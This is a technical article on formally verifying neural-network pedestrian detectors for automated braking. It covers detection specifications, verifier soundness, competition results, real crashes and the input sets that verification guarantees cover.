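# Formal Verification of Pedestrian Detectors and What It Can Guarantee

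## Pedestrian detectors, formal verification and safety cases

A pedestrian detector is a neural network, followed by some ordinary code, that takes a camera image and returns a rectangle around each person it finds. Automatic emergency braking relies on such a detector to tell a person in the road from a traffic cone. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves correctly on every input in a stated set. Engineers have used it for decades on hardware and conventional software, and began applying it to neural networks more recently. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues point out in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (2024) that most of the work on neural networks has concerned image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image.

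*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) argues for verification because simulation and road tests can exercise a complete vehicle but guarantee nothing about untested situations. The survey also describes the obstacles: networks can have billions of parameters, cameras are hard to model, and perception has no formal specification, which would state precisely which inputs count and what the output must satisfy on all of them.

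### From image to boxes

The YOLO family of detectors is a convenient example because a standard benchmark for verification tools and a published emergency-braking demonstrator both use a version of it. Some older detectors worked in two stages. One program proposed around 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object, and a classifier then judged each region. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) replaced these stages with one network that produces all its bounding boxes in a single pass, which is why YOLO is called a "single-stage detector".

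The original YOLO design scales an image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each 64 pixels wide. Suppose the scaled image contains one pedestrian, who fills a rectangle 60 pixels wide and 160 high, centred 300 pixels from the left edge and 250 from the top. That centre lies in the fifth cell of the fourth row, so training pushes the network to describe the person in the output for that cell.

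For every cell, the network outputs two candidate boxes, each described by five numbers: the two coordinates of the box's centre within the cell, its width and height as fractions of the whole image, and a confidence score. A perfect box for this pedestrian would have a centre of (0.69, 0.91), a width of 0.13 and a height of 0.36. The confidence score is the network's estimate of the product of two quantities, the probability that the box contains an object and how closely the box fits that object. A low score can therefore come from a doubtful object or a badly fitting box, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish them.

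Each cell also has one set of class probabilities, covering 20 classes in the original, including person, dog and bicycle. The software multiplies these by each box's confidence to give the box a score for each class. The full output is 1,470 numbers describing 98 candidate boxes, nearly all of which contain no object.

Two steps of ordinary code then reduce the 98 boxes to a handful. The code first discards every box whose score falls below a threshold. A lower threshold discards fewer real people but lets through more boxes with nobody in them. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking demonstrator that runs in a driving simulator. They set its threshold at 0.448, which kept false detections on their development images to about one per thousand images.

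The second step is non-max suppression. Neighbouring cells often produce boxes around the same person, so the code keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. Suppose three boxes pass the score threshold, with scores of 0.82, 0.64 and 0.51. If the first two mostly overlap and the third lies elsewhere, the code deletes the 0.64 box and returns the other two. Typical thresholds for a small YOLO network, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks for Real-Time Localization and Classification in Feedback Digital Microscopy* (2020), are 0.6 for the score and 0.45 for the overlap.

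Redmon and colleagues regarded non-max suppression as useful but not critical, adding 2 to 3 points on a standard accuracy measure. It deserves more attention for safety, because when two people stand close together, their boxes can overlap and it may delete the only one around the second person.

Later versions of YOLO change the numbers more than the sequence of steps. SMIRK uses YOLOv5s, which has 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces single-stage detection through the original 7 by 7 grid.

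### Labels, misdetections and false positives

Judging a detector requires labels, which are the bounding boxes that a dataset records as correct for its images. A label comes from a human annotator or a simulator and may not match the person's actual position. Borg and colleagues required each label to enclose the entire pedestrian and to be at most 10% larger, in either dimension, than the smallest box that does so.

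The usual measure of agreement between a label G and a detected box D is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(G, D) = area(G ∩ D) / area(G ∪ D), where area(G ∪ D) = area(G) + area(D) − area(G ∩ D).

IoU runs from 0, for boxes that do not overlap, to 1, for identical boxes. Suppose the detector returns a box of the right size for the pedestrian above, but 15 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 45 × 160 = 7,200 square pixels. Together they cover 9,600 + 9,600 − 7,200 = 12,000, so the IoU is 0.6. A shift of 20 pixels, a third of the person's width, lowers the IoU to 0.5, which is the usual pass mark and the one SMIRK uses.

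A misdetection is a failure to return an acceptable box for a pedestrian who is present, and a false positive is a box that matches no pedestrian. Studies differ in how they classify a misplaced box around a real pedestrian. Elboher and colleagues count a pedestrian as undetected if no box reaches the required IoU. Borg and colleagues count a box with an IoU below 0.5 as a false positive, and count a false negative only when the detector returns no box at all. A misplaced box therefore adds to the misses in the first study and to the false positives in the second, so comparing error rates across papers requires care.

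Missing a pedestrian and braking hard for nobody can both be fatal. In SMIRK's hazard analysis, missing a pedestrian is the more severe error, but the driver can still brake. When the car brakes hard for nobody, the driver can do almost nothing to correct it.

### The question put to a verifier

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network or to find an input that breaks it. Its task has a simple general form. Given a network f, a set of inputs X and a property Q:

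for every image x in X, does the output f(x) satisfy Q?

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simple example in which f returns its input unchanged, X is all numbers within 0.1 of 1, and Q requires an output of at least 1. The property is false because 0.99 is in X and gives an output of 0.99, but tests at 1, 1.05 and 1.1 would all pass. If X is narrowed to the numbers from 1 to 1.1, the property becomes true for the same function, so a proof applies only to the chosen X.

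Ideally, X for a pedestrian detector would be all images that contain a person, but nobody can write that down as a condition on pixel values. Researchers therefore usually let X be every image that differs from a single labelled photograph by at most a small amount ε at each pixel. Q may then require a box whose IoU with the label exceeds 0.5. A property that requires the output to stay acceptable under every small change to one given image is called local robustness.

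Three verdicts are possible:

- Proved: Q holds for every image in X.
- Counterexample: the verifier supplies a particular image in X for which Q fails, and anyone can run the detector on it to check.
- Unknown: the tool ran out of time, or its approximations were too coarse to settle the matter.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. A verifier that answers "unknown" to everything is sound but useless, so a sound tool may still prove very little. Definitions differ slightly on how to classify bogus counterexamples. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats them as a failure of completeness, whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) treats them as a failure of soundness. A false proof is the dangerous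 error for safety, because it comes with no input that someone could run through the network to check it.

The field's annual competition penalizes that error. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none and a wrong verdict loses 150. Some entrants were incomplete or unsound by design. SuperSimple, a basic tool, tries a quick attack and a quick proof and otherwise gives up. SobolBox samples the input set and may report that a property holds because the range of outputs it has found contains no violation, a method its author describes as unsound. The judges marked two of SobolBox's answers wrong. They also marked one answer wrong from the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on a benchmark that deliberately includes hard-to-find counterexamples.

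The competition includes a small YOLO detector. It takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and predicts five boxes for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, giving 845 candidate boxes. The property requires at least one box to keep identifying the same object, with a score above a threshold, under every permitted change to the image. It applies to the network's raw output, before non-max suppression. Of 72 instances of this property, α,β-CROWN proved 66 and left six undecided, while SuperSimple proved eight. No tool found a counterexample to any of them.

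Testing could not have established the same result, even for images this small. The image has 8,112 colour values. If each value may stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the set X contains up to 3^8112 images, a number with 3,871 digits. Most verifiers treat the values as continuous, which makes X infinite.

Testing instead estimates how often a detector fails. For example, SMIRK's requirements allow it to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and a large enough sample can support a claim that it meets this limit. Testing cannot rule out rare failures, because a detector that fails on one image in a thousand has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 randomly drawn test images without an error. But those images can show 3,000 different streets, whereas a local robustness proof covers a vast number of images that all look like the same photograph,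 so neither kind of evidence makes the other redundant.

### Operational design domain and safety case

A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately limited to single-lane rural asphalt roads in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

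A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that requires 34 items, including a description of the operating environment, the training data and the test results, and links them through explicit arguments. Under AMLAS, either testing or formal verification can serve as evidence that a trained network meets its requirements. The SMIRK team chose testing, which they judged substantially more mature. A proof about a detector would support one part of such an argument, and the other parts would still need evidence.

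### What a proof is worth

Suppose a sound verifier returns "proved" for a pedestrian detector. How much that result matters for the safety of a person crossing the road depends on the answers to four questions.

A verifier can prove that a detector satisfies Q, but Q may not capture what the verifier's users mean by safe. If Q requires only an IoU of at least 0.5, for example, a box that covers just half of the person can pass.

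X may not contain the images the car will meet. A set built around one stored photograph covers only slight variations of that photograph, so it leaves out a pedestrian in a different coat on a different street. An ODD describes the intended conditions in words such as "clear daylight", and turning those words into a set of images is a separate problem.

A proof about a detector may not hold for the software that runs in the car. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real software rounds its numbers. An attacker can deliberately exploit this mismatch. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) presents constructions that defeat verification without relying on a difference in numerical precision between the verifier and the deployed network. A proof about raw network output also doesn't cover the thresholding and non-max suppression that follow.

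Correctly detecting a pedestrian in one frame may not prevent a collision. In SMIRK, the detector runs only after the radar detects an object less than four seconds from impact, which at 70 km/h means about 78 metres away. If the detector finds a pedestrian, any of several further checks can still block the braking. A miss in one frame does not necessarily lead to a collision either, since the camera delivers ten images a second and SMIRK's requirements allow a miss in one frame out of five.

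## What counts as a safe detection of a pedestrian

Specifying a sorting program takes one line: the output must hold the same items as the input, in ascending order. Nobody has written an equivalent specification for detecting pedestrians. It would need a formula over pixel values that is true for images of a child in a raincoat or a man half hidden behind a van, but false for a shop-window dummy. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2017) acknowledged in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that image classification has no formal specification "in the usual sense". Ideally, they wrote, a classifier would give each image the label a person would give it. Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, called it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception.

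Huang and colleagues avoided defining the object and settled for local robustness. They assume that a person would put every image near a given photograph in the same class, and they call the network safe around that photograph if it also gives all those images the same class. A network that consistently classifies a pedestrian as a lamp post is safe under this definition, because the definition only compares the network's outputs with one another. Verifying that the output is correct as well as stable requires a label for the photograph.

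Pedestrian labels are based on conventions. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, point out that people disagree about what a pedestrian is because the concept is social. A person in a wheelchair probably counts, and a child on a scooter might. Whoever writes a dataset's annotation rules decides who counts, and every proof that uses the dataset depends on that decision.

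Labels also contain mistakes. The driving dataset nuScenes stores three-dimensional boxes, which researchers project onto the camera images to get two-dimensional ones. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* that this can leave boxes in the front camera's images around people whom only a side camera could see. They discarded every box whose centre lay outside the front camera's 70-degree field of view. A specification built on the unfiltered labels would have required the detector to find people who were not in the image.

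A rectangle is a crude outline of a pedestrian, since much of the area inside it is usually road or wall. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) argues that current measures obscure the errors that matter for driving. It proposes sorting errors using image segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel.

### Overlap and containment

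Even with a perfect label, someone must decide how closely a predicted box has to match it. The usual measure, IoU, can rank two boxes in the wrong order for safety. Take a label 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and compare two predictions:

| Predicted box | Shared area | Combined area | IoU | Covers the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 100, inside the label | 3,000 | 4,000 | 0.75 | No |
| 100 × 100, around the label | 4,000 | 10,000 | 0.40 | Yes |

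With the usual pass mark of 0.5, the narrow box passes and the wide one fails. But a car that steers as close to the box as it can would injure the pedestrian if it relied on the narrow box, and not if it relied on the wide one.

The same pixel error also lowers IoU more for distant pedestrians, because they appear smaller in the image. A sideways error of three pixels reduces IoU to 0.90 for a person 60 pixels wide and to 0.60 for a person 12 pixels wide. A single IoU threshold is therefore strictest for the people the car has the most time to respond to. In simulator experiments for *From Evaluation to Verification* (2021), Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues found that IoU fell linearly with the pedestrian's distance, and they proposed a measure that takes distance into account.

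Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, replace overlap with containment, defining a detection as safe if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box. Each edge of the predicted box must lie on or outside the corresponding edge of the labelled box.

The definition depends on an assumption about the motion planner, the software that chooses the car's path. Cheng and colleagues imagine a planner with no safety buffer, which never enters a box but treats everything outside it as free road. With such a planner, any uncovered part of a person is exposed. A more cautious planner can make the same detection safe. If the 40-pixel label corresponds to a person 60 centimetres wide, the narrow box leaves 15 centimetres uncovered, and a planner that stays half a metre away from every box would still avoid the person. The detector's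 permitted error and the planner's margin therefore have to be set together. Containment also protects the person only if the label encloses them, a premise that Cheng and colleagues had to add when they wrote their argument in formal logic.

Containment has a loophole: a box around the entire image contains every pedestrian in it. A usable specification needs an upper limit on size as well, and IoU can supply one. When a predicted box D contains the label G, the shared area is the label itself and the combined area is the prediction, so

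IoU(G, D) = area(G) / area(D).

Requiring containment and an IoU of at least 0.5 therefore limits the prediction to twice the label's area. Both boxes in the table fail this test, the narrow one because it leaves out part of the person and the wide one because it is too large.

The right limit depends on how much harm needless braking does. At the same scale as before, the 100-pixel box extends 45 centimetres beyond the person on each side. This hardly matters on an open road, but on a narrow street it can push the box of someone walking along the pavement into the car's lane, and the car brakes for a person who was never in its way. Cheng and colleagues propose enlarging every box by a fixed factor to correct boxes that are too small, but this makes such braking more likely. One very large box can also contain two people, which may be enough to avoid hitting them but doesn't help predict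 where each will go.

### Which pedestrians, and how soon

A detector that misses someone 150 metres away usually gets many more chances. The stopping distance gives a rough idea of when the chances run out. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. If half a second passes between the image and the start of braking, and the brakes then slow the car by 7 m/s², it needs

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 7) = 6.9 + 13.8 ≈ 21 metres.

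If a wet road halves the available braking, the same car needs almost 35 metres to stop. Therefore, a fixed radius in a specification is right for only one combination of speed and surface.

A pedestrian's distance to the side of the car's path matters too. Without braking, the car covers those 21 metres in 1.5 seconds, and someone walking at 1.5 m/s moves more than two metres in that time. The detector may therefore have to detect someone who is still on the pavement.

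Lyssenko and colleagues turned this reasoning into a score for each pedestrian in their 2024 study. They start with reachable sets. The reachable set R(τ) of a car or a pedestrian contains every position it could occupy at time τ, given its present motion and an assumption about how that motion can change. The worst-case time to collision is the earliest moment at which the two sets meet:

TTC = min{τ : R_car(τ) ∩ R_pedestrian(τ) ≠ ∅}.

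The calculation ignores how likely each movement is, even though the pedestrian may have no intention of stepping into the road. It can also show no danger to a person standing right beside a slow car, because the car's reachable set is small, even though the car may be about to accelerate. The researchers therefore combine the collision time with plain distance, giving the collision time twice the weight.

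One study defined a critical zone as a collision time below 1.7 seconds and a distance below 20 metres, for a car obeying a 30 mph limit. This zone contained 159 people, or 2.1% of the pedestrians in the nuScenes validation set. With ordinary training, the FCOS detector found 91.8% of them, against 64.9% of the pedestrians in the non-critical zone. An average over all pedestrians mostly reflects people in no immediate danger, so here it would have understated how well FCOS detected people in the critical zone. For another detector, the same average could hide poor detection close to the car.

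Lyssenko and colleagues then changed the training to penalise the network more for missing a critical pedestrian. If the network gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.5, the highest criticality score doubles the penalty. FCOS's detection rate in the critical zone rose from 91.8% to 95.0%, and that of a second detector, RetinaNet, from 88.1% to 90.6%. The gains are encouraging but small in absolute terms. With 159 people, FCOS's misses fell from about 13 to 8. Its precision was only 0.32, so roughly two in three of its boxes matched no labelled pedestrian. The researchers could not work out how many of those false boxes lay in the critical zone, because a box with nobody in it has no true position in the world. For FCOS, using distance alone worked as well in the critical zone as using the combined score, so the more elaborate calculation may not always be worthwhile in training.

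*Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* (Topan, Leung and colleagues, 2022) also uses reachability to compute a "safety zone" that contains the obstacles critical to safety. In the paper's tests, this zone captured dangerous perception errors better than a simpler baseline.

The same pedestrian in the same photograph can be critical when the car is travelling at 50 km/h and not critical at 10 km/h. To verify a requirement of this kind, the property therefore needs the car's speed and the pedestrian's position and motion as inputs alongside the pixels, and somebody has to supply them.

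### Hidden people and missed frames

Cheng and colleagues describe the hazard as a failure to identify an "un-occluded" pedestrian within a certain distance. A specification has to exempt some hidden people, since no camera can find someone who is completely behind a van. It is harder to decide which partly hidden people to exempt. The nuScenes annotators grade visibility on a four-step scale, and in Lyssenko and colleagues' tests FCOS found more people at each higher grade, even in the critical zone. A specification could exempt the lowest grade, but that grade includes people whose head and shoulder a careful driver would notice.

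The planner also has to slow the car down to allow for anything the specification excuses the detector from seeing. If a child can appear from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, a car travelling at 50 km/h can't stop in time even with a flawless detector, because it needs 21 metres. With the same delay and braking, it can stop within 10 metres only below about 32 km/h.

Engineers can write a tolerance for brief misses in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time. A requirement for a detector might read

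G[ person in zone ⇒ F[0, 0.3] box covers person ],

where G means "at every moment" and F[0, 0.3] means "at some moment within the next 0.3 seconds". With ten images a second, this permits three misses in a row but not four. At 50 km/h, the car can then travel 5.6 metres between one acceptable box and the next, and the stopping distance has to include them.

Multiplying per-frame miss probabilities would probably underestimate how often a detector exceeds the permitted gap, because misses in consecutive frames are unlikely to be independent. If a detector misses 5% of frames, multiplying gives four misses in a row about six times in a million. But consecutive frames show nearly the same person in nearly the same pose and light, so whatever caused the first miss is likely to cause the next three.

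Seshia and colleagues would rather begin with the whole vehicle, whose task is easier to define than perception. Their example for emergency braking is

G[ car moving ⇒ distance to surrounding objects > Δ ],

with Δ as the minimum safe distance. The formula is precise and never mentions what a pedestrian looks like. It is also strict to the point of unfairness, since someone who walks into the side of a crawling car violates it whatever the detector did. The harder problem is to work backwards from it. Seshia and colleagues had derived constraints on a network's inputs from such a property, but they used them to decide where to search for failures and did not regard them as a specification for the network. They also observe that misclassifications differ in importance, and call for work that connects requirements on the vehicle to requirements on its components.

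### Human recognition as the standard

Another approach leaves "pedestrian" undefined and judges the detector against human eyesight. If people can still recognize what is in an image after a change, the detector should too.

Hu and colleagues (2020) build each requirement from a type of change to the image, a range of strengths of that change, and a rule for every output. For example, if the image shifts sideways, the boxes must shift by the same amount, their sizes and classes must stay the same, and no object may appear or vanish. Faint noise must not change the output at all.

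One test of the noise requirement used the object detector YOLOv4 and a single street photograph. According to a mathematical model of human vision, Gaussian noise in that image is invisible up to a variance of 0.067. At a variance of 0.001, YOLOv4 began to label a sign as a traffic light and detected a car it had missed in the clean image. Detecting the car is an improvement, but it also violates the requirement, which requires the detector's results to stay consistent with those on the clean image, including its mistakes.

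Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, replaced the vision model with measurements on about 2,000 people. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and had to choose between "car" and "not car". The images were either originals or had one of eight alterations, including frost, blur and changes in brightness. For each alteration, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of images and collected five people's answers to every image, for a total of 80,000 answers.

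They scored the visible damage to each image on a scale from 0, for a change that is invisible or harmless, to 1. A statistical test then located the level of damage at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. That level was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for blur and only 0.48 for random colour changes. Up to the limit t, the requirement is

accuracy on images altered by at most t ≥ accuracy on the original images.

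A companion requirement is that answers be consistent with each other, which can be checked without labels. None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, although many came close. The accuracy of the widely used ResNet50, for example, fell from 99.53% to 99.08% with added noise.

These requirements are weaker than the slogan suggests. They concern averages, which the researchers estimated by sampling, so a classifier can meet them and still fail on images that any person would recognize. They also compare the network with its own performance on clean images. In the paper's example, a network that is right on only a third of the originals and a third of the altered images satisfies the accuracy requirement. Similarly, a detector that misses a third of pedestrians in sunshine could pass if it also misses a third in frost. The experiment covered the recognition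 of cars in whole images, and a version for pedestrians would need new measurements because the limits depend on the task and the kind of image. The method does not cover some changes that don't affect human recognition, such as a different coat, because nobody has expressed them as formal transformations.

Hu and colleagues present human performance as a minimum, which is reasonable, but detectors are meant to improve on human drivers, who miss pedestrians too. Drivers often miss people because they are looking elsewhere, and the experiment largely removes that failing by showing participants an image and asking about it. However, a 200-millisecond glance at a still picture may be a lower standard than several seconds' view of a moving scene. At night, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) can also detect people no driver could see. A specification that required only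 human performance would excuse a car for hitting anyone its passengers could not have seen either.

### A bicycle, a robotaxi and a poster

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed what the car's software had made of her:

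| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
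| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The radar first registered the pedestrian when the car was more than 100 metres away. At about 44 mph, and with the delay and braking assumed earlier, the car needed some 38 metres to stop. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, so a test that requires the correct class would have recorded a failure throughout, while one that only requires the system to mark something at the right place would have recorded a success for more than five seconds.

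Neither result shows what went wrong. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions and restarted its path prediction, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was walking across the road. Its designers also had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A requirement that could catch the loss of history would have to span several frames: the software must keep the history of an object that stays in view, even when its class changes. Uber changed its software to do this after the crash.

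The detection failure was one of several causes. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then suppressed braking for one second, as designed, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

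The crash also shows that a standard based on what people can see in camera images can fall short of what a driver at the scene could see. In the forward camera's recording, the woman becomes visible about two seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 38 metres away and had almost no distance to spare. Under a requirement based on that recording, the system would not have had to detect her until then, although the radar had registered her 3.6 seconds earlier. The investigators, who visited the site at the same hour, found that visibility was considerably better than the video suggests.

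A person holding a bicycle also complicates labelling. If the labelled box encloses only the person, a predicted box can contain the whole labelled box and still leave out the bicycle's front wheel. A planner that relies on the predicted box may then steer into the bicycle.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that it then classified the crash as a side impact and pulled over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet. Koopman (2024) bases his analysis of the crash on two investigations commissioned by Cruise, a legal one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering consultants Exponent.

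According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the other car struck her. IoU and containment both test boxes around people in view, and nothing in that finding suggests the taxi would have failed either test at that stage. The dangerous error came later, and Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists a failure to detect where the woman was among the reasons the car moved off again.

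Cameras that look along the road mostly cannot see a person under the chassis, so an exemption for hidden people would cover that person. The exemption should end once the system has seen somebody. If a person disappears from view close to the car, the car should stay where it is and treat the person as still there until its sensors show that the space is empty. This requirement concerns the system's memory, so it cannot be expressed as a test of a detector on separate images.

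Skateboarders violate a different assumption, that pedestrians move at walking speed. *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2026) relates an example from ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise from a system's limitations rather than from faults. In the example, detection algorithms ignore a person on a skateboard because that person moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data. In a single image, the skateboarder may look like any other person standing upright. A relevance measure can also wrongly assume walking speed. In 1.5 seconds a walker covers about two metres and a skateboarder moving at 5 m/s covers more than seven, so a reachable set calculated for walkers would leave the skateboarder out of the critical zone.

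A detector can meet containment and detection-rate requirements perfectly while putting a box around every advertisement that shows a person, because both requirements apply only to people who are present. Requiring consistent answers makes this worse, because a detector that labels a poster as a person in clear weather must then do the same in fog. A reflection in a shop window is even harder to label, because the person is real but isn't where the image shows them.

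A separate limit on false positives closes part of the gap, but only where the image contains enough information to tell the cases apart. From far enough away, a life-size photograph on the back of a van can produce the same pixels as a person standing in the road. The detector should respond differently to the two scenes, but it has to give the same answer when the images are identical. A specification can require a box in both cases, even though this causes some needless braking, or it can allow the system to use further evidence, such as depth measurements or the figure's movement between frames.

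## Which images a guarantee covers

A proof about a pedestrian detector covers only the images in its input set X. The simplest sets contain slight variations of one photograph. Larger sets contain images that a moving camera could capture, that a simulator could render, or that match a plain-English description. These sets are closer to real traffic, but they usually rely on an assumption that the verifier does not check.

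### Small changes to every pixel

Local robustness uses a pixel ball, the set of all images within ε of one photograph x₀:

B(x₀, ε) = {x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i}.

The guarantee doesn't depend on what caused the change to the image. It covers sensor noise, a slight change in brightness and a small deliberate manipulation, and the proof doesn't require a model of the camera or the scene.

The ε in these guarantees is very small. In Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 verification competition, the benchmarks built on networks trained to be verifiable use values from 1/255 to 8/255, or one to eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Networks trained for larger balls are less accurate. One network trained for ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that it stayed correct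 throughout the ball around 66.0% of test images. When the same design was trained for 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

Even the larger of these balls usually excludes the next frame of a video. Suppose a pedestrian's dark trousers have a pixel value of 40 and the pale road behind them has a value of 180. If the edge of a trouser leg moves by one pixel, the pixel it uncovers changes by 140 steps. A pixel that the edge partly crosses takes on a mixture of the two values, so a ball that allows changes of one step permits a movement of 1/140 of a pixel, and one that allows eight steps permits about 1/17. At a scale of 40 pixels to 60 centimetres, someone crossing the road at 1.5 m/s moves ten pixels in a tenth of a second.

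Enlarging the ball to include the one-pixel shift does not help. This would require an ε of 140/255, and a ball of that size also contains a uniformly grey image, because no pixel value is more than 127.5 steps from mid-grey. A detector could then satisfy the property only by reporting a pedestrian in that grey image.

Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) measured the same problem in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The two most similar images of each digit differed by far more than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 competition. One test image of a 1 was 0.53 away from the closest training image, but a change of only 0.2 to that training image was enough to make the network read it as an 8. Any ball around the training image that is large enough to include the test image therefore also includes an image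 the network misreads.

Pixel balls are a sensible description of faint noise, but they exclude images with a printed patch on someone's coat, because the patch changes relatively few pixels by a large amount.

### Changes with a physical cause

When an edge moves, many pixels change a lot, but they change together. An input set can use this by describing the cause of the change. It starts from a photograph x₀ and a transformation T with a few parameters κ, each of which may vary within a range B:

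X = {T(x₀, κ) : κ in B}.

A single parameter can describe a change such as brightening the whole image. Researchers often add such a transformation to the front of the network as extra layers, so that the verifier searches over the parameters instead of the pixels. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a benchmark of this kind for bias fields, which brighten or darken an image smoothly from one area to the next. The benchmark uses 16 parameters in place of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image.

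This is exact only if the verifier supports every operation in the transformation. *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of a wildfire detector, had this problem with blur. The manufacturer's formula contains operations that are hard for current verifiers to handle, so the researchers trained a four-input network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector. They argue that the imitation error is negligible compared with the sensor's noise, which may well be true, but the proof covers only the imitated blur. Proving a bound on the error and adding it to the set as extra pixel noise would extend the proof to the manufacturer's blur.

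Camera motion is harder, because what a camera sees after moving depends on the shape of the scene. For a flat surface there is an exact answer. A homography, a map that keeps straight lines straight, connects any two views of it. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use it to turn a range of camera movements into bounds on each pixel. If the camera rotates by R and shifts by t, the homography is

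H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹,

where K holds the camera's focal length and image centre, and n and d give the direction and distance of the surface.

For each pixel of the new image, the method finds the matching point in the original photograph and takes its brightness, blending neighbouring pixels where necessary. As the camera turns, the pixel's brightness follows an irregular curve, perhaps from the black border of a sign to its white centre and on to a grey background. The verifier needs straight lines guaranteed to stay below and above this curve.

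The method first fits a line to sampled points, which says nothing about what happens between them. It then uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the gap between line and curve can change. Suppose a proposed lower line is too high by 0.02 at one sample and by 0.01 at the next, a tenth of a degree away, and the gap changes by at most 0.5 per degree. Between the two samples, the line can be too high by at most

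(0.02 + 0.01) / 2 + 0.5 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.04.

Lowering the line by 0.04 makes it a valid bound for the whole interval. If this bound is too loose, the method splits the interval and repeats the process.

The result assumes that the surface is flat, that the camera behaves like an ideal pinhole once software has corrected for the lens, and that nothing comes between camera and surface as the viewpoint changes. Road signs and lane markings fit these assumptions well, but pedestrians do not, because a person standing in front of a wall shifts by a different amount in the image than the wall does when the car drives forward. If the camera only rotates, however, t is zero, the term that describes the surface disappears, and H is correct for a scene of any shape. For pedestrians, the method could therefore cover a vibrating or slightly misaligned camera, but not the car's own movement.

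Durand and colleagues tested 100 images from each of three collections. The table shows the share for which the verifier proved that the answer stays correct for every rotation of up to 5 degrees.

| Camera rotation | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (left or right) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

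Roll only rotates the picture, and training often includes rotated pictures, which probably explains the better results in the first row. The zeros for traffic signs are partly due to the verifier running out of time on 178 of the sign queries. For the digits, the proved share fell sharply as the movement grew, from 76% at 1 degree of yaw to zero at 10 degrees. A more realistic test used a network that judges whether a runway is visible. The verifier proved only 16% of its test images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree, although this network had no robustness training.

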